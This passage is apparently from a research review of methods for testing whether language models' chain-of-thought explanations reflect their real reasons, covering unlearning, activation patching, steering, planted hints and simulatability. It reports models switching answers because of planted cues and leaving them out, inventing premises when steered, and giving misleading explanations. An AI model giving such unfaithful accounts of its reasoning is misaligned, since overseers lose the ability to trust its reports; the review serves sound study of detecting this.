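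The same idea would work for stated reasons. A researcher would unlearn one step and then remeasure ff-soft for the others in the edited model. In the example above, the ff-soft for the date of sound recording rises from 0.05 to 0.68 after the compact disc's date is unlearned. But this method finds only the backups that someone thinks to test, and the model's real chain about Washington never mentions sound recording.

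Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other parts don't switch on when something goes missing. Instead, they push against the main part all the time, and removing it releases them. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons by degrees, and measured how much other parts further along contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

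$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal: 1 is normal, 0 is none and −1 is fully reversed. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which means that the part worked against the main neurons.

On this account, an answer may stay the same because the erased fact had a small net effect, even if the model has no second route to that answer. Suppose the compact disc's date adds 4 to the log odds of No and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response. Erasing the date removes both, so the log odds fall by only 1. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false verdicts read from a single token, so their account may not extend to questions that combine several facts.

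Findings about attention heads and neurons also may not apply to facts. These experiments disabled parts of the model for one run, whereas FUR retrains the weights. Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that backup routes could explain why FUR found almost nothing beyond its controls in the 70B model, but nobody has tested this.

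### What a changed answer shows

If a clean edit flips the answer, the model needed the erased knowledge. But it may need some knowledge whichever way it reasons, so the flip alone doesn't prove that its stated reasons drove the answer.

For example, the model needs Washington's dates whether it compares them with the invention of the compact disc or of sound recording. Unlearning step 1 could therefore flip the answer even if the model made only the comparison with sound recording. FUR would then count the whole chain as faithful, although its main claim, about compact discs, played no part in producing the answer.

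The eyeglasses chain from Mitsuhashi and colleagues has the same problem. Its first step defines refracting light as bending it. Without that definition, the model could no longer interpret the question, so its answer might change regardless of how it had originally selected among eyeglasses, mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. The next step, "Which object bends light?", makes no claim, but it has enough content words for FUR to unlearn it, and a changed answer would count as evidence of faithfulness.

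This undermines the claim that ff-hard gives a lower bound on faithfulness, even if every edit is clean. Let $f$ be the true share of faithful chains, $s$ the share of those that flip, and $q$ the share of unfaithful chains that flip because they mention something every route needs. The measured rate is

$$h = fs + (1 - f)q.$$

If no unfaithful chains flip ($q = 0$), $h$ can't exceed $f$ and the bound holds. But if 30% of chains are faithful, and 70% of these flip along with 40% of the unfaithful ones, then $h = 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49$, well above the true share of 0.30. With clean edits, ff-hard is a lower bound on the share of chains that mention at least one thing the direct answer needs, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

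Tutek and colleagues are also too generous in claiming that one faithful step shows that a chain captures the gist of the model's reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava added hints to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one option, and selected cases where the model switched to the hinted answer but its chain of thought didn't credit the hint. Llama 3.2 3B produced 745 such chains, of which FUR could test 400 and classed 304 as faithful. Some of the edits probably changed the answer by damaging the model, since there were no control edits. But even if none did, all 304 chains left out a hint that is known to have changed the answer.

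Zaman and Srivastava call such chains incomplete rather than unfaithful. That is defensible, since leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the chain false. But a reader who wanted to know why the model chose that option would still miss a large part of the explanation.

Sun and colleagues use a more informative score, the share of steps that flip the answer. A three-step chain in which only Washington's dates matter scores one third instead of one. But the score also depends on how the model writes. Three sentences of padding would halve it, and two facts that can each support the answer alone would both count as zero. When Sun and colleagues trained models to write chains with higher parametric faithfulness, the chains stated relevant facts more explicitly. The training may have made the chains better reports of what the models rely on, or it may have taught the models to mention more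 of the background that any route to the answer needs.

It would be better to report which steps flip the answer and what they contribute. We learn more about the model's reasoning from a step that favours one option over the others, such as the compact disc's date, than from a definition of a word in the question.

### Why FUR uses direct answers

FUR has the edited model answer directly, without a chain of thought, because the text of a new chain could itself change the answer. Giving the model its old chain wouldn't help, because the prompt would then contain the erased date.

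The remaining assumption is that the model reasons the same way with and without a chain of thought. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* describes two extremes: step-by-step reasoning, where the final answer depends only on the written step, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the question. The assumption could fail because a model answering directly has no written step to depend on, but the same model may rely heavily on its written steps when it has them. Strictly speaking, FUR tests whether a chain of thought describes how the model answers when it doesn't write one.

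Requiring matching answers also excludes many questions. Each cell below gives Tutek and colleagues' percentages of correct answers, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82 / 84 | 70 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 68 / 74 | 44 / 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73 / 77 | 67 / 76 | 50 / 56 | 61 / 65 | 55 / 57 |
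| Mistral 7B | 71 / 77 | 74 / 73 | 71 / 72 | 63 / 70 | 35 / 46 |
| Phi-3 mini | 91 / 87 | 80 / 85 | 61 / 79 | 62 / 71 | 59 / 59 |

Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations. The largest gain was 18 percentage points, for Phi-3 mini on sports. FUR excludes questions whose answer changes when the model writes out its reasoning, so it excludes at least 18% of these questions. The share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy gain. The sports questions have two options, so if a share $x$ of the answers went from right to wrong, $0.18 + x$ went from wrong to right, and FUR excludes $0.18 + 2x$. Only 21% of the answers were wrong after a chain of thought, so $x$ is at most 0.21 and FUR excludes between 18% and 60% of the questions.

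The case that the written reasoning drove the answer is strongest for questions where the model's answer changed when it wrote the reasoning. Phi-3 mini's flip rate of 54% on sports excludes these questions and covers only those where the model could reach its answer without writing anything. Tutek and colleagues suggest that future work could let the edited model use a chain of thought and measure how sensitive it is to changes in the wording, but they haven't tried this.

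### Long reasoning, arithmetic and closed models

The restriction limits FUR much more for reasoning models. If a question takes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the direct answer will often be wrong and FUR will exclude the question. If the two answers match, the question may have been easy or the direct answer may have been a lucky guess. So FUR can test these models mostly on questions where they didn't need their long reasoning.

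Long chains also contain more redundancy. A model may derive a result twice, check it by another method, or abandon a line of thought halfway through. Even if the whole chain accurately records the model's reasoning, unlearning one of two derivations may not change the answer, and unlearning an abandoned attempt shouldn't.

Testing steps jointly would quickly take too long. Tutek and colleagues' figures imply roughly six seconds per edit, excluding evaluation, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. A chain of 5,000 tokens might have 200 sentences, and unlearning them one at a time would take about 20 minutes. Unlearning each of the 19,900 possible pairs would take well over a day for a single question. Zaman and Srivastava used a reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, in several of their other tests but ran FUR only on three small models. FUR was among their slowest experiments, some of which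 took more than a week.

Letting a reasoning model write after the edit brings back the problem of new text in a worse form, because the model may work out the removed fact. For example, a model that has lost the compact disc's date might still recall that the discs need lasers and that lasers date from the twentieth century. *REDaCT* (2026) proposes an unlearning method for reasoning models and defines the task to include preventing this kind of indirect reconstruction.

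Arithmetic raises a different problem because a calculation relies more on a skill than on a stored fact. Suppose one reasoning step is "36 plus 59 is 95." An edit that makes "95" less likely after that sum might leave the model's ability to add intact, and the model could then calculate the answer again. A stronger edit might damage addition in general, and then the answer would change whether the model carried the 1, as described in its explanation, or used the two parallel computations that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither result would show which method the model used. Proofs and computer programs probably have the same problem, because their steps also apply general skills to particular cases.

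Only a closed model's owner can run FUR on it, so the published results come from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Those results are a poor guide to larger models, because the corrected effect shrank so much with size even within the Llama family. A company could publish results for its own models, including the control edits, without releasing the weights.

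## What do ablation, patching and steering add?

Weight edits can show that a model needs a piece of knowledge, but not which of several possible computations produced a particular answer. Interventions on activations come closer to showing this, because a researcher can change what the model computes at one layer and one word while it answers. Each intervention takes a single run instead of a round of training, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

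The drawback of an activation test is that the researcher needs a hypothesis about where the compact disc's date appears inside the model and in what form. If the hypothesis is wrong, the answer may stay the same even though the model used the date. FUR requires only the sentence about compact discs, because training determines which weights change.

Most of these tests target the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each position in the text. Every attention and feed-forward layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

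### Adding, removing and copying

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the vector $h$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A common way to find $v$ is to average the activations over texts that involve a concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

Ablating a direction $r$ of length 1 removes whatever $h$ contains along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

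For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot r = 2$ and ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. Steering adds the same vector whatever $h$ is, but the size of the change from ablation is $|h \cdot r|$, which depends on $h$. Ablating two directions of equal length can therefore change $h$ by very different amounts, which makes it harder to design a fair control.

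Later layers can also write a removed direction back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model, which suppressed most of the behaviour under study. In one test, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses but preserved the behaviour, so changed wording alone doesn't show that an ablation worked as intended.

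Activation patching needs two prompts, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that doesn't. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again with some activations copied from the clean run, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

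where $\ell$ is the model's score for the clean answer. Suppose the score for No is 5 when the question mentions a compact disc and 1 when it mentions a quill pen. If copying the values at "compact disc" into the quill pen run raises the score to 4, recovery is 0.75. Some papers call this quantity "faithfulness", but it describes how well the copied parts reproduce the model's behaviour, not whether an explanation is faithful.

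In this example, the copied values carry most of the difference between a disc and a pen. That difference includes the date, but also the fact that the disc is modern and records sound.

### The same removal as a weight edit

Ablating a direction can have exactly the same effect as a weight edit. Say a layer multiplies its internal values $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Removing $r$ from that output gives

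$$Wx - r\,(r^{\top}Wx) = (I - rr^{\top})\,Wx,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The same output comes from leaving the run alone and changing the matrix once:

$$W' = (I - rr^{\top})\,W.$$

Because $r$ has length 1, $r^{\top}W' = r^{\top}W - (r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}W = 0$, so the edited matrix adds nothing along $r$ for any input. If the layer also adds a constant vector, that vector needs the same projection. The earlier formula for feed-forward layers treats vectors as rows, so the edit becomes $V' = V(I - rr^{\top})$, where $V$ is the matrix that FUR trains.

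Editing one matrix removes only what that layer would have written. For an attention head, it deletes a single term from the residual stream, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes. Keeping $r$ out of the stream requires editing every matrix that writes to it, including the embeddings, according to *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024). The equivalence also fails in some models because they rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

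So weight edits and activation edits aren't very different in kind. But if $r$ stood for "1980s", the permanent weight edit would remove that decade for every subject. The temporary activation edit can be limited to where the model processes "compact disc", which is closer to testing the stated reason.

### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria used patching to test post-hoc explanations in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They changed a few words in each question so that the correct answer changed, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, one word and one layer at a time. This gave a table of effects for the answer, $C_a$, and another for the explanation, $C_e$, averaged over the explanation's words. Their score, Causal Faithfulness (CaF), is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

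$$\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\|C_a\|\,\|C_e\|}.$$

It is 1 if the same words and layers matter in the same proportions for both, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In one question about whether two sentences contradict each other, a pre-trained 9-billion-parameter model's answer depended partly on the phrase "red curtains". The table for its explanation didn't highlight that phrase, which lowered the score.

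Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 100 questions from each of three datasets: CoS-E (commonsense questions), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another) and ComVE (recognising nonsensical statements). Each cell gives CaF, multiplied by 100, first for the pre-trained model and then for the version trained to follow instructions.

| Model size | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
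|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 / 25 | 8 / 11 | −6 / 44 |
| 9B | 18 / 39 | 26 / 41 | 24 / 40 |
| 27B | 34 / 37 | 34 / 39 | 39 / 51 |

The instruction-trained model scored higher in all nine comparisons. But the pre-trained models were given three worked examples before each question and the others none, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

A CaF score of 40 is also hard to interpret. The original and altered runs are identical until the first changed word, so all the effects start there. Both tables therefore tend to have large values around the changed words, even if the explanation has little to do with how the model chose its answer. Yeo and colleagues found that these words usually had more causal weight than the chosen answer option, especially when the model was explaining. A useful baseline would be the CaF of an explanation known to be wrong about the model's reasons,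 but they compared CaF only with other faithfulness metrics and with GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility. On CoS-E, one of those metrics, which compares the importance of input words, gave the instruction-trained 9B model 89 and the 27B model 15, while CaF gave them 39 and 37.

CaF also does not account for what the explanation claims. An explanation that dated compact discs to the wrong decade could draw on the same words and layers as a correct one. CaF also needs a separate run for every word and layer, so a 60-word question in a 40-layer model takes about 2,400 runs, which removes much of its computational advantage over weight edits.

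### Looking for the stated fact inside the model

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does check the content of explanations. The researchers asked a model two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The intermediate fact here is that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. After the model answered and explained itself, another language model extracted the intermediate fact from the explanation. The researchers then looked for that fact in the activations from the original run, using Patchscopes, a method that turns a model's internal values into words. They counted the explanation as faithful if the fact turned up in at least one of the places they searched.

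All figures below are percentages. The middle two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | True intermediate fact found inside | Explanation matches, correct answers | Explanation matches, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
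| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the true intermediate fact only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes went straight from the film to the country. Such a shortcut would make a two-step explanation unfaithful. But the models may have represented the fact in a form that Patchscopes couldn't read.

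Patchscopes could also find Bergman when the original run hadn't identified him. It inserts the internal values into a new run of a model, and the remaining layers of that run could themselves work out that Bergman directed *Persona*. Even finding Bergman in the original activations wouldn't show that the model used him to reach "Sweden".

For classifying news articles and legal texts, Bhan and colleagues intervened instead. They built a direction $c$ for each concept that an explanation mentioned, subtracted it from the activations with a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and fitted a line to the probability of the model's original answer:

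$$p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda.$$

The faithfulness score is the share of mentioned concepts whose effect $\beta_1$ is positive and statistically significant. For correct answers, it ranged from 53% to 96% across models and datasets and did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

As printed, this rule has the wrong sign. If the model relied on a concept, subtracting it should lower the probability, so $\beta_1$ should be negative. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but it makes the scores hard to interpret without the code. The test also compares each effect with zero instead of with the effect of a random direction, so an effect caused by general disruption could count as evidence that a concept mattered.

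Bhan and colleagues then steered the Gemma models along a "faithfulness" direction, built from explanations that their two-step test had classed as faithful or unfaithful. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful by the same test. Steering away from a hallucination direction did the same for 9% to 10%. Either edit may simply have made the models more likely to name the right person.

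### Steering a model while it reasons

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, including anachronism questions much like the compact disc one. They averaged the activations just before the chain of thought separately for Yes and No answers, then subtracted the No average from the Yes average to get a direction. On the anachronism questions, a random Yes case scored higher along this direction than a random No case at least 98.8% of the time in every model. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped more, the figure was 69% to 88%.

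They then added the direction at every token of the chain of thought. This flipped more answers than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. The random direction still flipped many answers, and its flip rate levelled off near 50% at high strengths, as expected from guessing. The gap was widest in the largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less. In a separate reasoning model, neither direction flipped many answers.

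The flipped chains show how a model can fit its reasons to an answer. In one case, a model was steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other chains stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

These two failures differ in how informative they are. Because Cox and colleagues steered the reasoning as well as the answer, the false claim about Messi might have led to the wrong answer. When the premises are true and the answer contradicts them, the written reasons are much less likely to have driven the answer.

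An early answer doesn't make the stated reasons false, since the chain of thought may accurately report reasoning that has already happened. Early answers can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its anachronism answers.

A failed steering test is also ambiguous. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning on a synthetic search task, found that a model's activations contained a lot of information about whether its final answer would be correct, but cautions that a direction involved in the later reasoning may not be the best one for steering it. Cox and colleagues chose each layer by how well they could read the answer from it, so better directions might have had larger effects.

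### Asking a model what researchers injected

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report the intervention itself. Lindsey added a direction for a known concept to the activations of several Claude models, told them that this might happen, and asked whether they noticed anything. One direction was the activations for text in capital letters minus those for ordinary text. With this direction added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

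In an experiment closer to asking a model for its reasons, Lindsey put the word "bread" in the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added a direction for bread to the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its own output therefore depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

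Lindsey requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. This resembles the causal test for the compact disc, except that the outcome is the explanation instead of the answer. But an injected concept is strong and unnatural. Lindsey also warns that models still usually fail, and that they may invent the rest of what they report.

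Other explanations remain possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes follow-up work that reproduced the effect in open models and examined whether the models were merely detecting that the text looked unlikely given the injected concept. A little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. A model can evidently learn to report some internal states, but nobody has shown that this makes its stated reasons for ordinary answers more faithful.

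### A planted cause and three kinds of evidence

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. To make the cause known, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to the start of each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The three main models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, they almost never mentioned the expert.

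| Model | Rise in the cued answer (points) | Explanations that credit the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37 |

When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the cue may have played no part in producing it, or may have influenced it without being mentioned. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at the cued option, X, and compared the original cue with one naming another wrong option, X′. Because the answer was fixed, any difference would be in the explanation.

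Most of the tests read the probabilities for the explanation's first word. Let $p$ be these probabilities under the original cue, $p'$ under the other cue and $p^*$ after an intervention, and let $u = \log p' - \log p$. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}.$$

It equals 1 if the intervention moves the probabilities as far as changing the cue does.

Three kinds of evidence might suggest that the explanation draws on the cue, and each needs its own control.

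**Attribution** is a search for a few parts of the model that account for most of the cue's effect. The control is a random set of the same kinds of parts from the same layers, since some parts matter for any fluent text. In the explanation, the top 24 parts recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random set. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

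**Transport** copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. This moved the explanation by 0.194 when the copied run contained the original cue, which might look like evidence that the cue's representation carried over. But a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Writing $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$ for the two effects, Eftekharizadeh separates a generic part $G$ from a cue-specific part $C$:

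$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}.$$

Here $G$ is about 0.19 and $C$ is about −0.003. The generic effect came from pasting the activations for the cue's words onto the wrong words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, $C$ was −0.0009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.011. A cue that named an impossible option still produced a clear generic effect but no cue-specific effect.

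**Recoverability** concerns whether the activations reveal which option the cue named, and whether changing that information changes the explanation. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part $\beta$ that depends on the cued option. For the same question, subtracting the activations for one cue from those for another cancels the question's part and leaves $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, which is rescaled to length 1 to give the direction for that pair of options. On questions left out of the fitting, the $\beta$ terms accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in how the activations changed with the cue.

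Neither removing this direction at the position where the model gives its answer nor replacing its value with the one from the other cue had a measurable effect in Qwen3 1.7B. In Qwen3 8B, replacing the value had a statistically detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

The attribution and transport results are preliminary because Eftekharizadeh ran both tests only on samples of at most a few dozen questions and stopped them during development. Eftekharizadeh tested only recoverability on the large held-out set.

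### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, where removing the direction moved the explanation's first-word probabilities 0.28% as much as changing the cue did (95% interval 0.22% to 0.35%). This effect looked specific to the cue because, in all three repetitions, it was larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations.

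A stricter control undermined this result. Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options for each training question, refitted the directions by the same procedure, and removed the resulting direction. This reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule fixed in advance required the upper end of the 95% interval for this share to be below 50%, so the result did not meet it.

A larger edit didn't cause the result. All the directions had length 1, but removing them could change the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh measured the actual changes. The scrambled edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones. The random edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real ones, so that comparison was less fair than the equal lengths suggested.

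Still, the scrambled direction may contain some information about the cue, because the fitting procedure builds it from the same activation differences, each of which reflects a change from one cued option to another. Scrambling the labels mixes these differences but doesn't remove them. Erasing the scrambled direction could therefore weaken the model's record of which option the expert named, much as unlearning a shuffled reasoning step may remove part of its claim.

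That makes the scrambled control strict, so some of the 61% to 76% may be a real effect of the cue. The real direction had a significantly larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions. But the total effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so the part due to the cue would be very small even with a perfect control.

### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on Llama 3.2 1B, where one of the two interventions passed. Replacing the direction's value moved the explanation 0.047% as much as changing the cue did (95% interval 0.020% to 0.075%). The effect was larger than that of both controls in all three repetitions, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it.

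The audit of edit sizes weakens this result. The real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit as large as the real one would have reproduced very roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, and the result might well have failed the test. When Eftekharizadeh removed the direction instead, the edits were similar in size and the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

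Another confound affects all four models. The answer under discussion is always X, so the original cue agrees with it and the other cue contradicts it. A model might respond to this disagreement without representing which option the expert chose. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would need to change the option the cue names without changing whether the cue agrees with the answer.

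### Why a failed control means "not established"

An intervention that fails a control doesn't provide good evidence that the explanation used the cue, but the explanation may still have used it. Eftekharizadeh edited one direction at one position, in layer 2 or 3, and chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read. That method tends to select early layers, where the information is still close to the original words, whether or not the explanation uses it there. The model might also encode the cue in a way that no single direction captures, or spread it over several positions.

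The expert's sentence also stays in the prompt while the model writes its explanation, so the model can still attend to it directly after an edit at the position where it answered. Changing the cue slightly shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word. Some information about the cue therefore reaches the explanation, though it may only be whether the expert agreed with the answer.

The same caution applies to a test of the compact disc's date. If the model still answered No after a "1980s" direction was removed at the words "compact disc", it might have retrieved the date at a later word or represented it in another direction. As with unlearning, this result would count against step 2 only if the same edit changed answers to other questions that need the date.

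## How do weight edits compare with tests that change only the text?

All the tests described so far need access to a model's weights or activations. Most published tests of stated reasons change only the text the model reads, which takes far less compute and works on closed models. These tests often disagree with FUR about the same chain of thought, partly because the methods use different definitions of a faithful explanation.

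### Planted hints

Say a model answers No to the compact disc question. A researcher adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Yes" and asks again. If the answer switches to Yes, the hint caused the switch, and the new chain of thought counts as faithful if it credits the hint. The researcher excludes questions where the answer doesn't switch to the hinted one.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023, using hints such as worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. Later studies tested reasoning models. Zaman and Srivastava cite 2025 work by Chua and Evans that found these models mention hints more often than other models.

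Their own results are less encouraging. On two datasets, the reasoning model Qwen3 32B did not credit the professor in 165 of the 227 cases where it switched to the hinted answer, or 73%. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, was also 73%. Qwen mentioned subtler hints even less often. It left out hints in the question's metadata 95% of the time, and black squares marking the suggested option in all but one of 117 cases.

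Someone also has to decide whether a chain credits the hint. Searching for the word "professor" isn't enough, because a chain can mention a hint in order to reject it. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with their labels on 80 of 100 chains, but with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that they found 16 chains that credited the hint and the judge found 14, with only 5 in common. So the judge got the overall rate about right but was often wrong about which chains credited the hint.

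The test also works only if models fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models will stop doing so as they improve, leaving nothing to measure. Qwen3 32B still followed the professor on 31% of questions.

### Corrupting the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed four tests that leave the question alone and change the chain of thought:

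- **Early answering** cuts off the end of the chain.
- **Adding a mistake** makes a step false, for example by dating the first compact discs to the 1780s.
- **Filler tokens** replace the whole chain with dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the chain but keeps its meaning.

In the first three tests, a changed answer is evidence of faithfulness because it suggests that the answer depended on the text. After a paraphrase, a changed answer is evidence against faithfulness. Sun and colleagues measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, rather than only whether the answer changes.

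The result of a mistake test can depend heavily on how the test treats the steps after the mistake. In Sun and colleagues' version, the model writes the rest of the chain again after the mistake, while Tutek and colleagues leave the other steps as they were. One of Tutek and colleagues' questions asks whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o mini changed the first step to call Eminem a talented mathematician, but the chain still ended with the point that clever rhymes about numbers aren't the same as solving complex mathematical problems. A model that still answers No may be following the rest of the chain, so its answer doesn't show that the original first step was irrelevant.

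Early answering and filler tokens test whether the model needed the written chain to reach its answer. Tutek and colleagues decided against using either as a baseline because the model doesn't need the chain for the questions that FUR uses.

### Editing the question

A third group of tests changes the question and checks whether the explanation changes with it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model asked why might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" into the question changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy, but if the answer stays the same, it shouldn't.

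Each insertion therefore either changes the answer or doesn't, and the explanation either mentions it or doesn't. The score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two. Let $a$ be the number of insertions that changed the answer and got a mention, $b$ those that changed it without a mention, $c$ those that got a mention without changing it, and $d$ those that did neither. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

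With invented counts of 12, 8, 8 and 72, the score is $(864 - 64)/1600 = 0.5$. Unlike the hint test, this score penalises explanations that mention irrelevant changes, so a model can't do well by mentioning everything.

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward two models for mentioning inserted text when it influenced their answers and leaving it out when it didn't. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.66 on the question types used in training and 0.69 on other datasets. But training on random inserted words carried over only weakly, and in only one of the two models, to sentences giving the user's opinion. The models may have learned to spot a particular kind of insertion more than to report causes in general. In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The predictions became fairly accurate,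 but the models still left influential insertions out of their explanations.

Matton and colleagues (2025) edit whole concepts instead of single words. In a medical question, they might change the patient's sex, then compare how much this affects the answer with how often the model's explanations cite the patient's sex. They call the agreement between the two causal concept faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses combinations. When they applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

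CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, computes the cosine similarity between the input words' contributions to the answer and their contributions to the explanation. It estimates each word's contribution using Shapley values, which average over many combinations of the other words. It doesn't edit the question to test any particular reason. As with Yeo and colleagues' CaF, an explanation could draw on the right words and still get the date wrong. Tutek and colleagues tried CC-SHAP on their questions and got no valid score in 90% of cases, because the words' contributions to the answer were often exactly zero.

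### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. The chain about Washington should lead a reader to expect a Yes for Ronald Reagan, who was president in the 1980s. But most readers would expect that anyway, so they measure how much the explanation adds. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, their score is

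$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. A typical pair described two real patients who differed in at most two features. Five language models, some also among the 18, acted as predictors. Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

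This is good evidence that explanations are informative, but most of that information didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

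Some explanations were also badly misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a choice between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

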